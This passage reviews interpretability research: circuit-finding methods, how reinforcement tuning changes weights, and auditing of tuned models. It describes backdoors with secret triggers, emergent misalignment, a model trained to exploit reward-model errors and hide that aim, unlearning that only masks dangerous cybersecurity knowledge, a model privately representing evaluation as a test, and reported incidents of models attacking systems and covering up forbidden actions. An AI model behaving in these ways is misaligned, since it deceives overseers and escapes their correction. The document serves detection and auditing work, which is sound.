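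An incomplete explanation of a model can look convincing. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". Six pieces of the model seem to explain this. Four carry the fact that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two recognise the verb and suggest a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability rises to 89.5%. But they leave out whatever keeps the model from predicting another word, and the probability fell below 0.05% when a search partly restored other pieces in the most damaging way.

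An explanation trained to withstand this search needed 150 pieces, and the probability still fell to 44.3% in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand all 150, and they note that their graphs show which pieces influence which others but not the full calculation that connects them. Parameter decomposition works on the original weights, but so far it has produced a list of pieces and some of the connections between them, which is less than Nanda and colleagues had for addition.

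The parts are good enough for a simple edit to the model. The researchers wanted the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces, a task they picked because it looked easy. They found a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon and changed its column by hand, which worked. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* saves computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of texts. This could make the method feasible on larger models, but it leaves the rest of the weights unexplained.

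### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers tried training models to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights until, in the sparsest models, only about one in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

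The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding every other unit at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

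The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as a key and the second's as a value, so at the end of the string the head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The rest presumably serve other purposes, and some of the units also respond to other things in ordinary code.

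A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way. The full circuit is more complicated than this. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other parts with 1,217 more.

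*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which is not true of the ordinary models it tested. Single weights are meaningless in ordinary models because the weights can be changed in many ways without changing what the model computes. Sparse training removes much of this freedom. For instance, rotating the residual stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so sparse training favours one particular set of axes.

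Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones, and they struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model to match an existing model layer by layer, using small networks called bridges to translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons worked less well. Used this way, the sparse model is another substitute for the original, and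 as with a transcoder, it is unclear whether the two work the same way.

### Complete and partial understanding

How much of a model people need to understand depends on what they want to conclude. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model sometimes plans its rhymes. To conclude that a model has no hidden plan to deceive its users, they would need to know that they hadn't missed one.

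Lindsey and colleagues apply this standard to their own method. They think it might catch some problems by luck but could easily miss a mechanism that matters for safety, so finding nothing should reassure people only slightly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous mechanism, and a method would detect that mechanism a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. With a method that detected such mechanisms 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

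Bushnaq and colleagues also argue for completeness, but their reason is different. They think a partial explanation can be wrong about the part it covers, and they suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw as the six-piece account of the princess, because other researchers rarely search for the most damaging removals. They want explanations of single sentences to eventually add up to an explanation of the whole model. They don't insist on perfection, because a determined search can always exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, and they admit they don't know how strict the test should be.

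The bracket counter, however, is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. Gao and colleagues understood only part of one small circuit, yet they correctly predicted a mistake in models they hadn't analyzed. Lindsey and colleagues also defend their graphs by comparing them to a microscope, which is useful for what it reveals even though it can't show everything. An experienced user can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, and the researchers found some things they wouldn't have thought to test for.

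Complete understanding may also be impossible. Lindsey and colleagues' most consistent finding was that even simple answers involve an enormous number of interacting parts. Gao and colleagues hope that automated tools can handle very large circuits, but they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more dismissive, calling mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest" in the title of a May 2025 article cited by *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

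Gao and colleagues suggest a compromise: thoroughly explaining a few important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. A sparse model bridged to a leading model would then have to match it only on texts involving those behaviours. Targeted parameter decomposition narrows the problem in a similar way. Both methods depend on someone choosing the right texts in advance. If a secret phrase triggers the dangerous behaviour, researchers could explain what the model does on every text in their collection and still miss that behaviour, unless the collection included the phrase or something close to it.

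## What outcome-based tuning changes, and whether the change can be read

A developer who tunes a model has its weights from before and after, and can subtract one set from the other. The difference might be easier to explain than either model, depending on how much of the network the tuning changes and whether the changes correspond to anything a person could recognise.

### How many weights change

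Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights before and after tuning in ten models that developers had tuned with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. They counted a weight as unchanged if its 16-bit value had moved by no more than 0.00001. By this count, tuning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

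| Method | Text the model learned from | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Its own attempts | DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO | Its own attempts | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| PPO | Its own attempts | Mistral 7B | 80.8% |
| DPO | Familiar answers | Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Familiar answers | Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| DPO | Unfamiliar answers | Zephyr 7B | under 8% |
| Supervised | Its own correct attempts | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |
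| Supervised | Other people's examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that most weights stay the same mainly because the model trains on text it was already likely to write. The scores themselves don't seem to be the cause. Most weights also stayed the same when a model simply imitated its own correct attempts, but almost all of them changed when DPO used answers unlike the model's own. The KL penalty had little effect. In one GRPO experiment, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with it and 68.8% without it.

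Tuning changed only 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights over about 8,000 steps, but the same share of a trillion-parameter network would be 140 billion weights. The changes were spread fairly evenly over all the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation scales, which barely changed.

The changes also lack the simple structure of a LoRA addition, which is the product of two small matrices. Their average rank was more than 99% of the maximum. A change can have high rank even if it affects few weights. For example, adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of a three-by-three matrix changes only a third of the weights, but no LoRA addition with a rank below 3 could reproduce it.

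### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with PRIME, a method that also scores intermediate steps, but froze every weight that had stayed the same in the first run. The new models did slightly better than those from the first runs. The DPO model averaged 41.9% on its tests instead of 40.3%, and the PRIME model averaged 72.2% on competition mathematics instead of 69.8%. The two DPO models matched on 94.0% of their weights, and the two PRIME models on 90.5%.

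That agreement is less striking than it looks, because neither run changed the frozen weights, so those had to match. If the first DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the released Tulu model, then only about two-thirds of the weights that were free to change ended at the same value in both runs. The same calculation for PRIME gives 59%. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but tuning with very small steps may not move many weights further than that.

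When two runs differed only in their random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The base model therefore influences which weights change but doesn't fully determine them. Developers can't currently use the method to save computation, because finding the subnetwork requires a full training run first.

### Changes that rounding hides

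Rounding could instead explain the unchanged weights. All the models in the study use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. This takes about 15 full steps in the same direction at Ring-1T's step size of 0.000002, but only one at the peak step size in Microsoft's pretraining.

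Noisy scores make changes even harder to see. If 400 steps all pushed a weight the same way, it would move by 0.0008. If each step were equally likely to go either way, the weight would typically end up only 0.00004 from where it started, which is barely enough to register. Training could therefore push on nearly every weight, but the saved file would show changes only where the pushes added up.

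Mukherjee and colleagues tracked PRIME's weights through training and found that 72% never changed, 8% changed and then changed back, and 20% changed consistently. These models were also in bfloat16, so the 72% could include weights with changes too small for that format to show. But rounding alone can't explain why training a model to imitate its own answers changed 9% of its weights while training it to imitate other text changed 93%, unless the runs also differed in step size or length. Comparing 32-bit copies from runs with equal step sizes would help distinguish weights that didn't change from weights whose changes rounding hid.

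The tuned model runs from the 16-bit file, so weights that are unchanged in that file are unchanged for anyone using the model. But rounding can mislead researchers who hope to learn from the pattern of changes which weights are important. In bfloat16, a weight near 0.1 has to move eight times as far as a weight near 0.01 before it shows any change, so large weights can look less involved than they were.

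### Which patterns change

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) examines the direction of the changes rather than their number. A matrix can be broken down into patterns of different strengths, as in the Muon optimizer example. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has strengths 3 and 1. Adding 0.1 to the 3 raises the strength of the strongest pattern to 3.1. Adding 0.1 to the zero in the top row instead turns the patterns slightly but barely changes their strengths, which become 3.002 and 0.999.

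According to *The Path Not Taken*, reinforcement learning makes changes of the second kind. The patterns' strengths stay nearly the same, and the strongest patterns turn only a little. This held for models trained to use tools over several turns and for models trained on human preferences. Supervised tuning changes the weights differently, and according to the paper, low-compute tuning methods designed around the strongest patterns may work poorly for reinforcement learning.

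We could learn little about what the network computes from unchanged strengths alone, because rotating a matrix preserves every strength but can ruin the network. The small turns are better evidence that tuning keeps the pretrained model's most prominent structure.

### How few numbers are enough

Full tuning may alter billions of weights unnecessarily. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-one LoRA could match full tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. LoRA fell behind full tuning in supervised training on large sets of examples. This difference is consistent with a score carrying much less information than an example answer.

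*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, a 2026 paper by John Morris and colleagues, describes tuning a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters by training only 13 numbers. Each number sets the strength of a fixed pattern of changes added to the frozen weights. The tuned model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, roughly as much as a short English phrase.

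Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model's knowledge of arithmetic, and of how to set out a solution, must already have been in the frozen weights. GSM8K is an easy test by current standards, so the result doesn't show that 13 numbers would be enough for olympiad problems or long software tasks.

This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that full tuning changes matrices in complicated ways, because they measured what training does when every weight is free to change, not how much change is enough to get the benefit. Much of the difference between two sets of weights may be incidental, which would make it harder to understand tuning by explaining every change.

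### Selecting abilities or adding them

These results support the view that tuning mostly selects abilities that pretraining has already produced. An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows how large the gain from selecting existing abilities can be. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese technology news report, says that the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without gradients. Astra could read the weights, run code and test the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds.

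The small model repeated itself until it ran out of space in 85 of 96 initial answers. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that two feed-forward blocks were writing to the residual stream, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The same approach hardly helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

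The edit raised Qwen's score sixfold without adding any new mathematics. A large benchmark gain is therefore poor evidence that tuning has taught a model something new. But this result comes from one small model with an obvious fault, so it can't show what most reinforcement learning does.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) argues theoretically that models can learn something from scores that examples leave out. It treats reasoning as a walk through a network of states towards a target, and analyzes how models learn to backtrack. Some states never appear in the example solutions, so imitating the examples doesn't change what the model does in those states. In reinforcement learning, the model reaches these states itself. The update to each choice depends on how often the model reaches that state and how much the choice shortens the rest of the walk.

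If *h* is the expected number of steps left, then at every state short of the target

*h*(state) = 1 + Σ *P*(choice) *h*(next state).

Suppose the model has taken a wrong turn. After the current step, going back would leave 4 steps and continuing would leave 10. If the model picks either with equal probability, the expected number of remaining steps, including the current one, is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. If training raises the probability of going back to 90%, the expected number falls to 1 + 3.6 + 1 = 5.6.

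Making small choices reliable can amount to a new ability on longer tasks, even if the model could already go back and training has again only selected. If a solution takes 20 choices and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 95% per choice, it succeeds in 36% of attempts. The model could learn the individual choices on shorter problems, where it sometimes succeeds, and then solve long ones it would practically never have solved before.

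Tang and colleagues' distinction between discovery and sharpening has the same problem. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether one counts steps or whole tasks. The scores could also carry enough information for more than selection. A thousand updates with 3,840 pass/fail scores each could supply up to 480,000 bytes, far more than the 26 bytes that were enough for GSM8K.

### Subtracting activations

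Since the weight changes are scattered, researchers usually compare activations instead. They run the original and tuned models on the same text and subtract the original's activations from the tuned model's. If the average activation is (2, 1) before tuning and (2.5, 1) after, tuning has added (0.5, 0).

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning on a narrow subject adds a strong, constant bias of this kind, even on unrelated text. Adding more of this bias to the activations made the model write text resembling the tuning data. An AI agent with access to the activation differences could identify the subject of the tuning far better than an agent that could only question the model.

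A sparse autoencoder can help put a name to such a difference. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* sets out the steps, which follow Wang and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the original model.
2. Tune the model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice.
3. Average each model's activations over the same prompts and subtract.
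4. Find the features whose directions best match the difference.

In small Llama and Qwen models, the matching features included ones for villains and gaslighting. The autoencoder in step 1 was trained only on the original model, so it can show that tuning strengthened an existing feature but has no entry for a feature that tuning created. A method built this way will tend to find that tuning selected existing features, even if some of the change is new.

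### Reading the change in neurons

In a November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons instead. Tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the tuned model has an obvious counterpart in the original, and a researcher can compare the two without training another network. They described each neuron by the passages that activated it most strongly and by the words its output promoted according to the J-lens.

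They applied this to models with three kinds of deliberately created behaviour. Some had backdoors, so they behaved differently when a particular trigger appeared. Others had emergent misalignment. The third group had undergone subliminal learning, picking up a trait from another model's output that seemed unrelated to it. In these models, tuning appeared to reuse neurons whose roles pretraining had already established.

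The researchers ran blind audits to find out whether this would help somebody who didn't know what the training had been. The audits, described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account, covered 68 LoRA additions, 63 from public sources and five made for the study. Ten were clean, and the other 58 had a hidden behaviour, such as believing a planted falsehood, exploiting a scoring rule or assuming the user's gender. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, received a folder for each model and no information about its training. It examined each of the 58 three times with each set of tools.

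| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the largest changes from tuning | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model produced text about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts included 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Examining the weights can therefore reveal behaviour that nobody has triggered, which is what a developer worried about a secret trigger phrase would want.

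Steering along the changes added 21 points, and neuron readings added 14. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, using descriptions of what each model had learned, so it may have scored explanations higher when they were phrased the way it would phrase them. The percentages cover only models with something to find. With only ten clean models in the sample, an auditor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 26%.

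Trained classifiers usually recognise harmful text better than neurons do, which is unsurprising, since a classifier can learn from labelled examples how to combine many signals. This advantage disappears when a developer doesn't know what a model has learned and so has nothing to label.

### Knowledge that tuning hides

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, a form of tuning meant to remove dangerous knowledge while keeping everything else. They tested 23 publicly available models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to pick A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, which is what random guessing would give.

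The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the original model had answered correctly. This test uses only output probabilities, so a developer could run it without looking inside the model.

Examining the models' internal activity helped explain why the two tests disagreed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), the methods that scored best on the standard test acted like a backdoor. They made certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text, which disrupted the calculation of the answer, while the same neurons stayed weak on other text. Four other methods, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted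 text less likely, seemed to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods also damaged the model's performance on unrelated text.

Each model has about 460,000 neurons. 凤凰网 reports that in several models, resetting a few dozen neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. Resetting random neurons had almost no effect. For two of the methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions for which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

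These causal tests are strong evidence that the knowledge survived in those models. The study didn't test whether the models could help somebody carry out an attack. Nine of the 23 failed to rank the right answers first, so some methods may remove more knowledge than others, though a badly damaged model would fail in the same way.

Real deletion might be difficult because facts are spread across many neurons. In the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap needed to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to erase 15 of the 18 facts they tested. When they interfered with the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges instead of García Márquez. They suggest that developers instead keep dangerous information separate right from the start of training. Anthropic lists one such method, which confines this information to a subset of the weights so that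 developers can remove it later.

### The auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the exercise that Amodei described, the model had a more complicated secret than most of the 68 models did. Researchers trained it to do whatever reward models score highly, including things they are known to score highly by mistake, and to hide this aim. Four teams then looked for what was wrong with the model without knowing how it was trained.

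Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to elicit the behaviour, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and it didn't find the objective. With four teams and several tools in use at once, we can't tell from the game how much interpretability contributed. Being able to search the training data may help a lot when some of the documents describe the flaw.

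Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took away that advantage. They trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description. They trained both copies by reinforcement learning, giving closer reconstructions a higher score. AI agents that used these descriptions outperformed agents with other tools at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

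The training requires only that the second copy can use the descriptions, not that they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but still checked important findings by other means.

### Tuning runs with no known answer

In all these audits, someone had planted a behaviour and could check the auditor's findings against it. A developer who has just tuned a model on thousands of different tasks has no planted behaviour to check findings against. The tuning may have changed many behaviours slightly, and some of the changes may be harmless or hard to name.

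The planted changes may also be unusually easy to see. Minder and colleagues suspect that the strong bias in their models comes from overfitting, or training too heavily on a small, uniform set of examples. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data largely removed the bias. They warn that narrowly tuned models might not be realistic substitutes for models tuned more broadly, such as base models trained to be chatbots. Their method would probably find much less in Ring-1T, whose tuning covered a far wider range of tasks.

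Researchers have also used some of these tools on real models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method helped its auditors diagnose several kinds of behaviour. It also revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and other methods supported these findings. The auditors were reading what the model represented on particular texts, not what a tuning run had changed. They also had no list of the model's actual problems to check against, so nobody can calculate what share they found.

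Real investigations often begin with a known incident and work backwards. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand models completely to more immediate safety work, including tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent cases included models attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey added that the newest models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may become a less reliable way to notice problems. An investigator who starts from an incident knows which behaviour to explain and which texts to examine, but a developer checking a new model before release knows neither unless an earlier test has found a problem.
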